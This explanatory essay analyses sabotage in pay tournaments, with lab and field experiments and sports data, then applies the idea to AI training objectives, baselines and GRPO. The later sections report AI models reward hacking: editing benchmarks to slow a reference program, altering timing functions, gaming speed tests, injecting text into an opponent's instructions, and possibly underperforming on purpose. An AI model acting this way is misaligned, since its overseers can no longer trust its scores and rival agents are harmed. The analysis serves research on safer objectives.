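The return on sabotage falls by the same proportion, so this much blurring affects both incentives the same way as halving the prize spread. An erratic sales method also reduces both incentives, because it too makes near ties rarer. Chowdhury and Gürtler noted in 2015 that economists had hardly studied how risk and sabotage interact.

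Drugov and Ryvkin (2020) point out in *How noise affects effort in tournaments* that a larger variance does not always weaken incentives. Suppose the difference in luck has a standard deviation of 5 in nine months out of ten and 100 in the tenth, and nobody knows in advance which kind of month it will be. The variance is about five times that of the original example, yet g(0) rises from 0.028 to 0.072 because luck differs little in most months. Drugov and Ryvkin show that effort does fall when noise becomes more "dispersed", which roughly means that every pair of percentiles moves further apart.

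A noisier comparison helps the weaker contestant and hurts the stronger one. If Ruth is 10 sales ahead on average, records bad enough to triple *s* cut her chance of winning from 76% to 59% and raise Karim's from 24% to 41%. Uninformative records would give each of them a 50% chance. Choosing the winner at random from *n* contestants gives each a chance of 1/*n*, which helps anyone whose chance was lower. Evenly matched contestants may all welcome a vague measure, because they keep the same odds and can work less.

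These figures assume that head office rewards whoever appears to have sold more. An employer who knows that the records are unreliable may rely on reputation instead. Blurring the records then helps whichever worker the employer already thought was better, even if that worker sold less that month.

If two workers' pay is linear in the difference between their sales, measurement errors that average zero don't change either worker's expected pay. A worker who cares only about average income gains nothing from the errors, and one who dislikes risk is worse off.

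### Telling noise from sabotage

Chowdhury and Gürtler distinguish sabotage from risk-taking by saying that sabotage needs a victim. Ruth's pursuit of the huge contract may reduce Karim's chance of winning, but her working harder would too, so a lower chance of winning cannot be enough to make him a victim. A better test is whether she lowered his actual result, or the score he would receive if the firm assessed him alone.

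Suppose a judge has to read a report from Ruth and one from Karim, and Ruth deliberately makes hers unreadable. If the judge marks the reports separately and guesses at hers, she has made only her own mark more variable. If the judge has to pick the better report and tosses a coin, she has made the comparison less reliable, and Karim is less likely to win if his report was better. This is still not sabotage, because his report would have earned the same mark on its own. It becomes sabotage if she intends her report to use up the judge's time, so that the judge overlooks the merits of Karim's report and would mark it lower even on its own. The same distinction applies to an AI model that argues obscurely before a judge.

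Tampering with records is sabotage in some cases and not in others. Adding errors that are as likely to raise Karim's recorded sales as to lower them is not sabotage, because it only makes the comparison noisier. Deleting a random half of all the sales records also adds noise, but it lowers Karim's recorded total, so it is sabotage if Ruth does it to gain in the comparison.

Peer review is harder to classify. If Ruth gives Karim's work a random mark, she lowers his expected mark if the work is better than average and raises it if the work is worse. She therefore has a reason to do this only to strong colleagues.

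## Evidence from workplaces, laboratories and sport

Saboteurs usually hide what they do, so there is little direct evidence from real firms. In 2015 Chowdhury and Gürtler found almost no field studies of sabotage outside sport. Sabotage is easier to measure in peer review, because researchers can compare the reviewers' marks with those that someone with no stake in the result gives the same work.

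### Colleagues who mark each other's work

Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm (2007), in *Tournaments and Office Politics*, had 160 students prepare letters for half an hour, in sessions of eight. For each letter, students filled in a form letter, printed it, addressed an envelope by hand and put the letter inside, which took 60 to 90 seconds. They then counted the envelopes in everyone else's box and rated the quality of one envelope from each, on a scale from 0 to 1. An experimenter did the same, as did a postal worker, whose assessment did not affect anyone's pay.

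Some students earned a piece rate of $1 per envelope, adjusted for quality. Others earned the piece rate and competed for a $25 bonus for the highest quality-adjusted output. In one version of this tournament, only the experimenter's assessment counted. In the other, the score was the average of the assessments by the experimenter and the seven rivals, so each student could gain by marking the others down.

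| Average per student | Envelopes made | Adjusted output, according to the postal worker | Adjusted output, according to peers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piece rate | 13.7 | 11.1 | 11.7 |
| Tournament, peers' marks ignored | 14.8 | 12.3 | 11.3 |
| Tournament, peers' marks counted | 12.3 | 9.6 | 7.6 |

The bonus raised output by about one envelope when peers had no say. When peers' marks counted, students made fewer envelopes than under the piece rate, and their rivals credited them with about two fewer adjusted envelopes than the postal worker did. In nine cases a student reported that a rival had produced nothing. Low marks for quality were more common than false counts, probably because they are easier to defend.

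Actual output fell because the students did less work, not because of the false marks themselves. Carpenter and colleagues attribute this to students expecting their peers to misreport their output. Only 60% of students in the last group expected their peers to report it correctly, compared with 88% across the whole experiment. When the researchers controlled for this expectation, the fall in output disappeared. This explanation is plausible but not certain, because the students were asked about their expectations after they had finished working, and those who had worked carelessly might also have expected low marks.

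In the two-player model described earlier, expecting sabotage does not discourage effort, because the rival removes a fixed number of sales. A low quality mark instead reduces the value of every envelope, so the student gains less from making each extra one.

Students also marked their rivals down by almost one adjusted envelope in the tournament where peers' marks were ignored. This evidence is statistically weak, but it suggests that competition can make people judge others more harshly even when they gain nothing by it.

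*Pay Inequity and Peer Dynamics* (Dugar and Kamei, 2025) reports a larger experiment with 630 experienced vegetable packers in West Bengal, India. The packers worked in anonymous groups of three and had three minutes to pack as many as 150 tomatoes into a basket. Each packer's score was the number of tomatoes multiplied by a quality mark between 0 and 1. The three prizes always added up to 1,400 rupees, but the spread varied. With the smallest spread, the winner received 600 rupees and the other two 400 each. With the largest, the winner received 1,000 and the others 200 each. These were large sums for workers who typically earned 400 to 600 rupees a day.

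In some sessions an expert packer assessed the baskets. In others the two rivals assessed them, and the expert secretly assessed the same baskets. The difference between the expert's score and the rivals' score measures sabotage.

| Average score | Spread of 200 rupees | Spread of 800 rupees |
|---|---|---|
| Expert decides the winner: expert's score | 73.3 | 87.1 |
| Peers decide the winner: expert's score | 72.3 | 74.2 |
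| Peers decide the winner: peers' score | 66.4 | 50.7 |
| Sabotage: expert's score minus peers' score | 5.9 | 23.5 |

Sabotage quadrupled when the prize spread quadrupled. Most of it was low marks for quality, while false counts removed only about one tomato at the smaller spread and four at the larger. When peers judged the work, the larger spread still led workers to pack about 16 more tomatoes, but so much less carefully that the expert's score hardly rose. Rankings based on the peers' marks differed from the expert's in roughly 30% to 40% of groups.

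After trying two prize spreads, each worker chose one for a final round. When the expert judged, 269 of 270 workers chose the larger spread. When peers judged, 91% of those who had tried spreads of 200 and 800 rupees chose the smaller one. In an additional test, the scheme with the larger spread also had a bigger total prize (1,750 rupees instead of 1,050), but 60% of workers still preferred the scheme with the smaller spread. Lazear argued that firms should compress pay to limit sabotage, and these workers wanted it compressed to protect themselves.

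Dugar and Kamei ran the main peer-judged sessions in December 2023 and the expert-judged sessions in June and November 2024, with workers from different villages. Differences between seasons or villages might explain part of the gap between peer and expert judging, though probably not all of the large gap in the workers' choices. The evidence for the effect of the prize spread is stronger, because the same workers marked their rivals under both spreads. However, these rivals were strangers who did not know whom they were marking, and colleagues who meet every day have more reason to fear revenge.

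### Larger prizes

Harbring and Irlenbusch (2009), in *Sabotage in Tournaments*, tested the effect of the prize spread with an abstract task, so they could compare behaviour with exact predictions. They divided 336 students in Bonn and Erfurt into groups of four that stayed together for 30 rounds. One student was the employer and chose the prizes. The other three were workers, and each chose a level of effort from 0 to 100 and a level of sabotage from 0 to 50. Both cost money, and sabotage cost more than the same amount of effort. Each unit of sabotage reduced each rival's output by one unit.

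The employer could pay all three workers equally or give the winner up to 192 points more than each of the others. The table compares the predicted effect of moving from equal pay to the largest spread with Harbring and Irlenbusch's estimate.

| Change per worker | Predicted | Estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | +56 | +21 |
| Sabotage committed | +16 | +8 |
| Output after sabotage | +24 | +5 |

Both effort and sabotage rose as the pay gap widened, but by less than the theory predicts. Effort fell further short of the prediction than sabotage did, so sabotage by the two rivals cancelled most of the extra work. An employer in this experiment could have narrowed the pay gap with little loss of output.

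The theory also does not explain some of the students' behavior. With equal pay they had no financial reason to work or to sabotage each other, yet in the basic version of the experiment they chose average effort of 25 and average sabotage of 6. Some of the sabotage may have been revenge, because the students stayed in the same groups. When the employer chose a higher total wage but kept the spread the same, effort rose by about 9 and sabotage did not change. Harbring and Irlenbusch suggest that workers could repay the employer's generosity by working harder, which also improved their chance of winning, whereas giving up sabotage would have reduced that chance.

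In the basic version, the students chose two numbers, called A and B. When the instructions called these "work" and "sabotage" instead, average sabotage fell from 9.5 to 7.1. It fell further, to 4.4, when all four members of a group could send one another messages. Employers who could communicate chose equal pay in 60% of rounds, against 29% in the basic version. But the messages had no clear effect on effort or sabotage in the last round, when the students had no future cooperation to protect.

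Employers seem to have anticipated sabotage. They offered unequal prizes in about 85% of rounds when workers could choose only effort, compared with 59% in the basic version, where workers could also sabotage. Falk, Fehr and Huffman (2008) found a similar pattern in *The Power and Limits of Tournament Incentives*, where a worker could either destroy all of a single rival's output or leave it alone. Workers destroyed output less often when the prize spread was small, and employers chose smaller spreads when sabotage was possible.

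Harbring and Irlenbusch also varied the number of contestants in *How Many Winners Are Good to Have?* (2008) and found virtually no effect on behaviour. This is consistent with Konrad's prediction about large fields, because in this experiment one act of sabotage harmed every rival at once.

### Sabotage for rank alone

Some people will pay to damage a rival even when rank has no effect on pay. In *The Dark Side of Competition for Status* (Charness, Masclet and Villeval, 2014), 585 students in Rennes and Lyon did the dull task of decoding numbers into letters. Each student received €1 per two-minute round, regardless of performance, and could read a magazine instead of working. The experiment lasted ten rounds, with new groups of three each time.

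Students who received no information about the others solved an average of 23.2 problems per round. When they saw how they ranked in their group, the average rose to 28.8. Other students saw their rank and could also pay five cents to remove one point from a rival's score. The victim could see the loss but not who had caused it. About 7% of students sabotaged a rival in any one round, and 35% did so at least once. When the computer also displayed a gold medal for the best performer and a donkey's hat for the worst, these figures rose to 14% and 51%. Without the medal and hat, students who committed sabotage spent an average of 20% of their pay for the round on it.

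In another version, students could pay the same price to add a point to their own score. For someone who cares about rank, this is better than sabotage because it improves the buyer's position against both rivals. Without medals, 15% of students bought points in a given round, about twice the proportion who sabotaged a rival. With medals, the two proportions were nearly equal.

Most of the harm again came from lost effort. Students who could sabotage one another solved 25.5 problems per round, 3.3 fewer than those who saw their rank but could not sabotage. The sabotage itself removed only 0.4 points on average. Students who never sabotaged anyone reduced their effort, even in rounds when nobody sabotaged them.

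Charness and colleagues conclude that the students wanted status and were not simply being nasty. Saboteurs tended to attack whoever ranked immediately above them or had tied with them, which nastiness alone would not explain. Revenge also seems to have played some part, because students who had lost points in the previous round committed more sabotage, even though they could not identify their attacker and were now in a different group. Students were less willing to attack others from their own school.

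The sums were small and nobody risked punishment, so the percentages are weak evidence of how common such behaviour is at work. The experiment does show that an organisation can create a reason for sabotage by publishing a ranking, even if no money depends on it.

### Leaders and hidden standings

Theory predicts that contestants will often concentrate their sabotage on a strong rival, and people in experiments pay attention to who is ahead. In the envelope experiment, Carpenter and colleagues estimate that when a rival had made four more envelopes than the student counting them, the student would typically report a lead of only three. They found no systematic undercounting of rivals who had produced less.

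*Information Policy in Tournaments with Sabotage* (Gürtler, Münster and Nieken, 2013) studies how the risk of sabotage discourages workers from taking an early lead. An organiser could reduce this problem by hiding the standings until the end, because potential saboteurs would not know whom to attack.

Charness and colleagues tested a weaker measure, blurring the standings. Students saw their own exact score, but each rival's score could appear up to two points too high or too low. Of these students, 50% committed sabotage at least once, compared with 51% when scores were exact. This is only weak evidence against hiding the standings, because an error of two points would conceal a narrow lead but not a large one.

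Hiding the standings may also reduce motivation. In the same experiment, when nobody could interfere with the scores, students solved about a quarter more problems if they could see their rank. The best policy therefore depends on whether contestants can harm one another.

### Reports from workplaces

Surveys suggest that mistreatment at work is common, but they rarely separate sabotage from other behaviour. Charness and colleagues cite a French government survey of almost 50,000 people in which 17% of workers said they had been victims of unethical behaviour, including sabotage. This figure does not measure how many of the culprits were trying to rank above a colleague in an evaluation.

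The Microsoft engineer's account of sabotage under the company's ranking system is also weak evidence, because a single report cannot show how common sabotage was or whether it was worse than before the company introduced the rankings. Some commentators have partly blamed the system for Microsoft's decline under Steve Ballmer, but that claim is even harder to establish because many other things affected the company's performance.

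In *Incentives for Helping on the Job*, Drago and Garvey (1998) asked workers in Australia how inclined the other members of their group were to help. They found less help where promotion incentives were stronger. This fits the theory, since withholding help, like sabotage, can improve a worker's relative standing by lowering rivals' performance. Harbring and Irlenbusch caution that workers had no financial reason to answer such sensitive questions accurately, and that company culture or personal sympathies may have influenced the answers. Firms with strong promotion incentives may also differ from other firms in ways that affect how much people help.

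Relative pay can also make workers less competitive. Bandiera, Barankay and Rasul (2005), in *Social Preferences and the Response to Incentives*, studied workers on a fruit farm. Under the farm's relative pay scheme, a worker who picked faster raised the group's average and so reduced everyone else's pay. The average worker was at least 50% more productive under piece rates, where picking faster did not reduce anyone else's pay. Under relative pay, the workers held back their effort rather than sabotaging one another, especially when they worked alongside friends, and only when they could observe one another.

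The fruit pickers knew their colleagues and could see who was working too fast, whereas the tomato packers competed anonymously against strangers. This may explain why the pickers held back and the packers turned to sabotage, although the two settings differ in many other ways. Holding back benefited the pickers, but the farm lost a large part of its potential output.

### Football, judo and horse racing

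Economists have used changes and differences in the rules of sport to test how the prize spread, the cost of sabotage and the closeness of the contest affect sabotage.

Football provides a test of how the size of the prize affects sabotage. Leagues used to award two points for a win and one for a draw, but a change to the international rules raised the reward for a win to three. In *Making the Beautiful Game a Bit Less Beautiful* (2005), Garicano and Palacios-Huerta examined the effect in Spain by comparing league matches with matches the same teams played in another competition, where the rewards had not changed. This comparison helps separate the effect of the new rule from any general trend in how the teams played.

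They measured productive effort by the number of forwards and shots on goal, and sabotage by the number of defenders and yellow cards. Both tended to increase with the bigger prize under the new rule, as they had in the laboratory. According to Carpenter and colleagues, the extra scoring effort and dirty play produced no net change in the number of goals.

Yellow cards and defenders are imperfect measures of sabotage, however. A yellow card may punish a deliberate foul, a clumsy tackle or an argument with the referee. Fielding an extra defender fits a broad definition of sabotage because it makes it harder for the other team to score, but it is an ordinary tactic and far from what most people mean by the word. Harbring and Irlenbusch add that researchers cannot observe what effort and sabotage cost a team, so the results are hard to compare with the theory.

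Balafoutas, Lindner and Sutter (2012), in a paper also titled *Sabotage in Tournaments*, used data from the judo world championships before and after a rule change in 2009. The change let each fighter unfairly obstruct the opponent once without penalty, and fighters then did so more often. This result is closer to the theory than the football result, because the new rule changed the penalty for sabotage itself.

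Horse racing offers a test of whether closer contests lead to more sabotage. In a handicap race, the organisers make better horses carry more weight so that the field is more even. Brown and Chowdhury (2017), in *The Hidden Perils of Affirmative Action*, studied 19,635 British races and found more sabotage in handicap races, as the theory predicts. But handicap races may also attract different horses and jockeys than other races do, so this comparison is weaker evidence than one based on a sudden change in the rules.

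In all these sports, officials watch the contestants closely and penalise many of the offences they see. The records therefore depend partly on how strict the officials are, and they omit whatever the officials miss. Players also usually know the likely penalty for a foul and can weigh it against the benefit. An office worker who withholds information may face no penalty, because nobody else knows it existed.

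## When an AI objective rewards sabotage: three conditions

Developers often train an AI model on a score that subtracts one number from another. For example, they may reward a coding model for each second that its program saves compared with an older program. The subtraction alone doesn't give the model a reason to slow the older program down. An objective rewards sabotage only if all three of these conditions hold:

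1. The score falls when the comparator does better.
2. The model's behaviour can affect the comparator or its measurement.
3. Training credits the model for that effect.

This test combines the economics of sabotage with research on the incentives of AI systems, and no single source states it in full. Even when all three conditions hold, a model might still not sabotage others, because honest work may score better or because the model may never try sabotage during training.

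### Where the conditions come from

Let R be the average result of a model's policy, C the comparator's average result, and *b* the weight that the score gives to the comparator. The score is then R − *b*C, and if the model changes its behaviour,

change in score = change in R − *b* × change in C

Lowering the comparator by one point adds *b* points to the score, so the model gains from doing this only if *b* is positive, which is the first condition. If *b* is negative, as in a team that shares its rewards, the model gains by helping the comparator. The second condition is that the model's behaviour can change C, because otherwise the last term is zero whatever the value of *b*. The same reasoning applies to a tournament, where the chance of winning falls as the rival improves.

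The third condition is that, to reinforce sabotage, an update must credit the higher score to the behaviour that lowered the comparator. This condition is needed because a model, unlike Ruth, can learn sabotage without foreseeing any gain from it.

Subtracting something that the model cannot affect leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Suppose policy A averages 70 points and policy B averages 62. Subtracting 60 gives 10 and 2, and subtracting 1,000 gives −930 and −938. A is 8 points better in both cases, because for any constant *c*

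(R_A − *c*) − (R_B − *c*) = R_A − R_B

The comparator may also vary at random, provided that its average does not depend on what the model does.

This calculation applies to average differences, not to prizes for winning. A prize for beating a fixed score can encourage gambling, as prizes for rank do, but the model still has no reason to sabotage a comparator it cannot affect.

### One score, three comparators

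Suppose a model can either work honestly and get a result of 70, or spend part of its time trying to lower the comparator from 60 to 40 and get a result of only 62.

| Comparator | Score for honest work | Score for attacking the comparator |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen reference | 70 − 60 = 10 | 62 − 60 = 2 |
| Live rival in the same environment | 70 − 60 = 10 | 62 − 40 = 22 |
| The model's own earlier result | 70 − 60 = 10 | 62 − 40 = 22 |

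Attacking a frozen reference fails and wastes time. *AI4AI-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can improve machine-learning code, uses such a reference. For tasks that involve training, it runs the original code with the same hardware, twelve-hour budget and evaluator as the agent's version, so only the source code differs. The reference stays frozen as long as the agent cannot reach the original code or the evaluator.

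A live rival is easier to harm, but most models do not harm one just because they can. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, let language models play text games on a system where they could insert text into their opponent's instructions. On average, the 12 models did so in 3.8% of three-game series. Seven never did, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 31.4%. The study tested finished models, so it does not show what models would learn if training rewarded winning this way.

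A model scored against its own earlier result can gain by starting poorly. This harms no rival, so it is not sabotage in the usual sense, but the incentive to lower the point of comparison is the same. It resembles the ratchet effect among employees.

### Reference programs that the model can edit

Speed tests often report a speedup, the reference program's running time divided by the new program's. If the reference takes 100 milliseconds, a model can achieve a fourfold speedup by writing a program that takes 25. It can also get that score by submitting a program that still takes 100 milliseconds and slowing the reference to 400. The score is a ratio rather than a difference, but it still falls when the reference gets faster.

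In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 models on tasks that offered opportunities to cheat, and gives an example of this kind. An agent told to make a matrix calculation four times faster edited the task's benchmark to add time to the reference and run fewer repetitions. These edits accounted for most of the measured fivefold speedup. Thaman calls the example a synthetic reconstruction of patterns that recurred across runs, so it is weaker evidence than a record of a single run and does not show how common the behaviour is.

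Some developers already guard against such sabotage. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) describes a test system for agents that write GPU kernels, small programs for graphics processors. The system restores the original numerical settings before timing the reference, so an agent cannot appear to do better by changing those settings to slow the reference down.

A stricter solution is to compare programs with a limit set by the hardware, which no program can change. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) does this, yet it rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5% of the total, for exploits. In some, the agent had altered the timing functions to report a shorter running time for its own program. This is cheating but not sabotage, because it does not affect the comparator. An objective that gives no reason for sabotage can therefore still reward other ways of gaming the score.

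### Starting scores that the model can depress

Rewarding improvement can make a bad first attempt valuable. In *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, Abbasloo and Cheng (2026) trained models with an earlier method called SCoRe, in which a model answers a question and then tries to correct its answer. In the second stage of training, each correct answer earned 1 point, and the second answer also earned a bonus of ten times its improvement over the first. The totals below leave out a small penalty for drifting from the original model.

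| First answer | Second answer | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 2 |
| Wrong | Right | 11 |
| Right | Wrong | −9 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 |

A model that could answer correctly at once would gain 9 points by first giving a wrong answer. The method does not discount later rewards, so the bonus counts in full towards the first answer. This incentive would disappear if training credited the first answer only with its own point.

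The average accuracy of the models' first answers rose from 53.3% to 55.3% for Qwen3-8B and from 27.0% to 32.9% for Gemma-2 9B. Other training methods raised Gemma's accuracy to about 37%. The difference might reflect some deliberate underperformance, but SCoRe's first stage also penalises changes to the first answer, which could explain it just as well.

In Abbasloo and Cheng's method, a model answers a question, writes an objection to its answer and then decides on a final answer. They warn that rewarding the model for correcting mistakes encourages it to degrade its first answer, and they report seeing this exploit in their codebase but don't say how often. In the final version, a correct first answer earns 1 point. A correct final answer normally earns another point, or 2 points if both the first answer and the objection were wrong. Apart from a smaller reward for judging the objection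 correctly, a model that gets both answers right therefore earns 2 points, and one that starts with a deliberate mistake can earn at most 2. First-answer accuracy rose for both models.

The method also removes a model's incentive to write a weak objection when it has to answer that objection itself. Abbasloo and Cheng leave the objection out of the update, so training never rewards the model for weakening it. The objections may still change as a side effect, because the same parameters produce both answers and objections.

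### Control incentives in causal diagrams

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) shows how to find such incentives from a causal influence diagram. The diagram represents an agent's decision, its utility (the quantity it tries to maximise) and other variables as points, with arrows showing which directly affect which. The test is to suppose that the agent could choose its effect on one variable separately from all its other effects. The agent has an "instrumental control incentive" on that variable if this choice would change its expected utility under every optimal policy.

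Everitt and colleagues proved that a diagram allows a control incentive on a variable if and only if a path of arrows runs from the decision, through the variable, to the utility. When Ruth's pay depends on the difference in sales, a path runs from her decisions through Karim's sales to her pay. Under a piece rate, no arrow leads from his sales to her pay, so no such path exists. Ruth would like to control the regional economy under a piece rate, but no arrow leads from her decisions to it. In Everitt and colleagues' terms, the economy has "value of control" for her, but she has no control incentive on it.

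Everitt and colleagues' main example is a system that recommends posts and earns a reward for each click. The posts can change users' opinions, which affect later clicks, so the system may gain by making users more emotional and therefore more predictable. They propose rewarding the system for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the users' original preferences. The system can still change people's opinions, but doing so no longer increases its reward. Developers could treat a live comparator similarly by recording its result before the trained model acts and scoring the model only against that record.

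The diagrams do not show how strong an incentive is or whether the agent gains by raising or lowering a variable. A path through a comparator could give the agent a reason to help the comparator rather than sabotage it, so the test also requires that the score fall when the comparator does better. The definition also assumes an optimal policy, which training may not produce.

### Hidden incentives and environment swapping

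Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, distinguish behaviour that would improve a system's score from behaviour the system would learn. They call an incentive "present" if some behaviour would improve performance. A present incentive is "hidden" if the system would not learn that behaviour even with unlimited capacity and training, and "revealed" if it would.

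In one experiment, a learner repeatedly chose whether to cooperate or defect. Defecting raised its current reward by half a point, while cooperating raised its next reward by one point. Krueger and colleagues set the learning algorithm to consider only the current reward, intending it to defect, and with ordinary training it almost always did.

They then added population-based training, which trains several learners at once and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Learners that had cooperated tended to have higher rewards when compared, so they survived, and large populations often learned to cooperate. The reward had not changed, but the selection step selected for a delayed effect that the learning algorithm ignored. A developer who picks the best of several trained models could select for delayed effects in the same way.

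As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues moved each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step. The benefit of cooperating then went to the next learner in that copy, so cooperating lowered a learner's standing relative to the others. Swapping reduced cooperation to nearly its ordinary level in most versions of the experiment, but cooperation remained as high as 20% in some versions with few learners and frequent selection. Swapping also did not work well in a simulation of news recommendation, where population-based training had made users' interests drift faster.

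Swapping could also reward sabotage. A learner that damages an environment before leaving it lowers a rival's score, which can improve its own chance of being selected in the best fifth. The gain would usually be small in a large population, because harming one rival helps all the others too. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton argue more generally, in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, that keeping the highest-scoring agent in a shared environment rewards harm to the rest. They suggest selecting on absolute performance instead.

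Later work shows that training can teach language models to exploit measurement errors. *CUDA-L1* (2025) reports that 82 of 250 programs generated in an early training run exploited a gap in the timing method, producing an apparent 18-fold speedup. Models can continue this behaviour when no reward is at stake. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes OpenAI's o3 model gaming speed tests in an evaluation that did not train it, and interprets this as behaviour learned in training. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) compared four pairs of models before and after training that used rewards to improve reasoning. In every pair, the later model exploited flaws in its tasks more often, by 32% to 170%. Most of these cases involve models inflating their own scores, so they support the condition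 about credit but do not show how often models attack a comparator.

### How models differ from employees

Unlike an employee, who dislikes effort and wants wages, a model need not tire of work or want its reward. Whether it has an incentive to sabotage depends instead on how harm affects its score and on what training reinforces. Similarly, male bowerbirds can wreck rivals' bowers without understanding the contest.

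The predicted amount of sabotage does depend on costs. An AI model has no personal cost comparable to Ruth's, so the formulas for the ratio of sabotage to effort and for the best prize spread do not apply to it. It may still have a limited number of steps, so sabotage would leave fewer for the task, and it may lose reward if a monitor detects tampering.

How often models cheat also depends on how hard the honest work is. Thaman made tasks harder without adding ways to cheat, so that the typical honest solution took 23 actions instead of 12. All 13 models cheated more, with o3's rate rising from 11.8% to 19.6%. *Kevin* (2025), which describes training models to write GPU kernels, offers an explanation. When a model cannot write a correct program, only its cheating attempts may earn a reward, so training reinforces them. When Thaman made cheating harder with protections such as moving the grader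 out of the agents' reach, cheating fell from 6.5% to 0.8% of runs with almost no loss of successful work.

Compressing rewards deters sabotage less effectively in models than in people. Halving the prize spread reduces Ruth's gain from sabotage without changing its downside for her. But halving all of a model's rewards leaves the ranking of its policies unchanged. Reducing rewards discourages sabotage only if another part of the score, such as a penalty for tampering, stays the same size.

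Other results depend on what employees want. A model in training doesn't need higher average rewards to accept risk, so the argument that comparison with rivals insures employees against shared luck doesn't apply to it. Removing that luck can still make training updates less random. A model also can't leave a contest to avoid sabotage. It could learn to work less when it expects sabotage, as the students who filled envelopes apparently did, but only if its training had exposed it to sabotage.

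Promises and threats also seem to affect models less than economics would predict. Roth and colleagues told models that they would receive rewards or punishments, or even that their existence depended on winning. This changed the rate of cheating only slightly, and Claude and Gemini cheated less under pressure. METR paid human testers for high scores and knows of only one who cheated the way the models did, though the testers had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late. What training has reinforced may therefore be a better guide to a model's behaviour than the stakes described in its instructions.

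## Advantage-based objectives: baselines and group-relative training

Developers often train language models on an answer's advantage, which is its reward minus a baseline. Subtracting the baseline can reward sabotage only if the model's answer can change the baseline.

### Why a baseline leaves the expected update unchanged

Suppose a model gives answer *y* with probability π(y) and receives the reward r(y). Its average reward is the sum of π(y)r(y) over all possible answers. Policy-gradient training moves the parameters in the direction that raises this average fastest. Write u(y) for the gradient of log π(y), which is the direction that makes *y* more probable. The gradient of π(y) equals π(y)u(y), so the gradient of the average reward is

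Σ π(y) r(y) u(y)

This is the average of r(y)u(y) over the answers the model gives. Training can therefore sample answers and move the parameters along each u(y) in proportion to the reward r(y).

If training subtracts a baseline *c* from every reward, the expected update changes by *c* times

Σ π(y) u(y) = gradient of Σ π(y) = gradient of 1 = 0

The probabilities always add up to 1, so their sum cannot change. The baseline may also be random, as long as it is independent of the sampled answer.

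For example, suppose a model gives answer X 60% of the time and answer Y 40% of the time, and one parameter shifts probability from Y to X. Then u is 0.4 for X and −0.6 for Y. The reward is 10 for X and 8 for Y.

| | Update after X | Update after Y | Average update |
|---|---|---|---|
| No baseline | 4.0 | −4.8 | 0.48 |
| Baseline of 9 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Baseline of 9, which Y lowers to 6 | 0.4 | −1.2 | −0.24 |

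A fixed baseline of 9 keeps the average update the same and removes nearly all of its randomness. In the last row, giving Y lowers the baseline. This makes the average update negative, so training makes the worse answer more common.

Engineers subtract a baseline to remove common noise, which is also why economists recommend comparing workers. A hard prompt lowers the reward of every answer to it, just as a bad month lowers both Ruth's and Karim's sales.

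### GRPO with a group of four

GRPO, which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, estimates the baseline from the model's other answers to the same prompt. Suppose the prompt is a maths problem and the group size, *K*, is four.

1. The model writes four answers separately. A and B are right and earn 1 each, and C and D are wrong and earn 0.
2. The average reward is 0.5. Subtracting it gives advantages of +0.5 for A and B and −0.5 for C and D.
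3. Many versions then divide by the standard deviation of the four rewards, here also 0.5, which gives +1 and −1.
4. The update makes A and B more probable and C and D less probable, in proportion to these advantages.

The average includes the answer's own reward, so strictly speaking the baseline does depend on the answer, but this only shrinks the advantage. A's reward is 1 and the other three rewards average 1/3, so the gap is 2/3, and A's advantage of 0.5 is three-quarters of that gap. A related method, RLOO, avoids the shrinkage by leaving the answer's own reward out of the average.

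The four advantages add up to zero, and A's advantage would rise from 0.5 to 0.75 if B were wrong. But A cannot make B wrong, because the model writes and the grader marks each answer separately. The second of the three conditions for a sabotage incentive therefore fails. With ordinary rewards, where each answer's reward depends only on that answer, GRPO gives the model no incentive to harm the other answers.

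Dividing by the standard deviation can still encourage gambling. With two answers per prompt, it turns every difference into +1 for the better answer and −1 for the worse one, so only rank matters. Suppose one kind of answer always scores 6, and another scores 7 with probability 60% and 0 otherwise. The risky kind averages 4.2, but it beats the steady kind 60% of the time, so training makes it more common. Without the division, training would favour the steady kind.

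### Rewards that depend on the group

Reinforcement learning tends to make a model's answers less varied, so some developers reward an answer for differing from the others in its group. DARLING, a method from 2025, multiplies an answer's quality score by a term that grows with its average distance in meaning from the others. Other methods penalise answers that match. Under these methods, one answer's content affects the rewards of the others, and therefore the baseline.

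Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, worked out what GRPO optimises in this case. For a group of *K* answers, they define two quantities:

- own(y) is the average reward that answer *y* earns for itself.
- ext(y), its externality, is the average total reward that the other *K* − 1 answers earn when *y* is in the group.

They proved that the expected update is proportional to the average of

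[own(y) + α ext(y)] u(y), with α = −1/(K − 1)

Apart from the shrinkage, GRPO multiplies u(y) by the reward of *y* minus the average reward of the other answers. To prove the result, we hold *y* fixed and average over the other answers. The reward of *y* becomes own(y), and the average reward of the others becomes ext(y)/(K − 1). With ordinary rewards, ext(y) is the same for every *y*, so it drops out like any other constant baseline, but it remains, with a minus sign, when rewards are group-dependent.

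The developer usually wants a high average reward for the whole group. Changing the probability of *y* affects both its own reward and everyone else's, so the correct gradient uses own(y) + ext(y), or α = +1. REINFORCE, an older method whose baseline does not depend on the answer, has α = 0 and ignores the externality. GRPO gives the externality a negative weight. With groups of two, α is −1, so lowering the rival's reward by a point helps an answer as much as raising its own reward by a point.

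The same factor appeared in the economics of large contests, where taking a sale from one of *n* − 1 rivals is worth only 1/(*n* − 1) as much as making one. As *K* grows, α approaches zero and GRPO becomes more like REINFORCE, but α never reaches +1. As in the economic case, the dilution does not help if one act harms every rival, because an answer that lowers every other answer's score by a point still gains a full point in the comparison.

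Gao and colleagues call this a tournament, although the advantage depends on the margin and not only on rank. It corresponds to paying Ruth and Karim an amount that is linear in the difference between their sales. A similar effect occurs in small populations, where natural selection can favour harming others because it acts on relative success.

### Two answers and a diversity bonus

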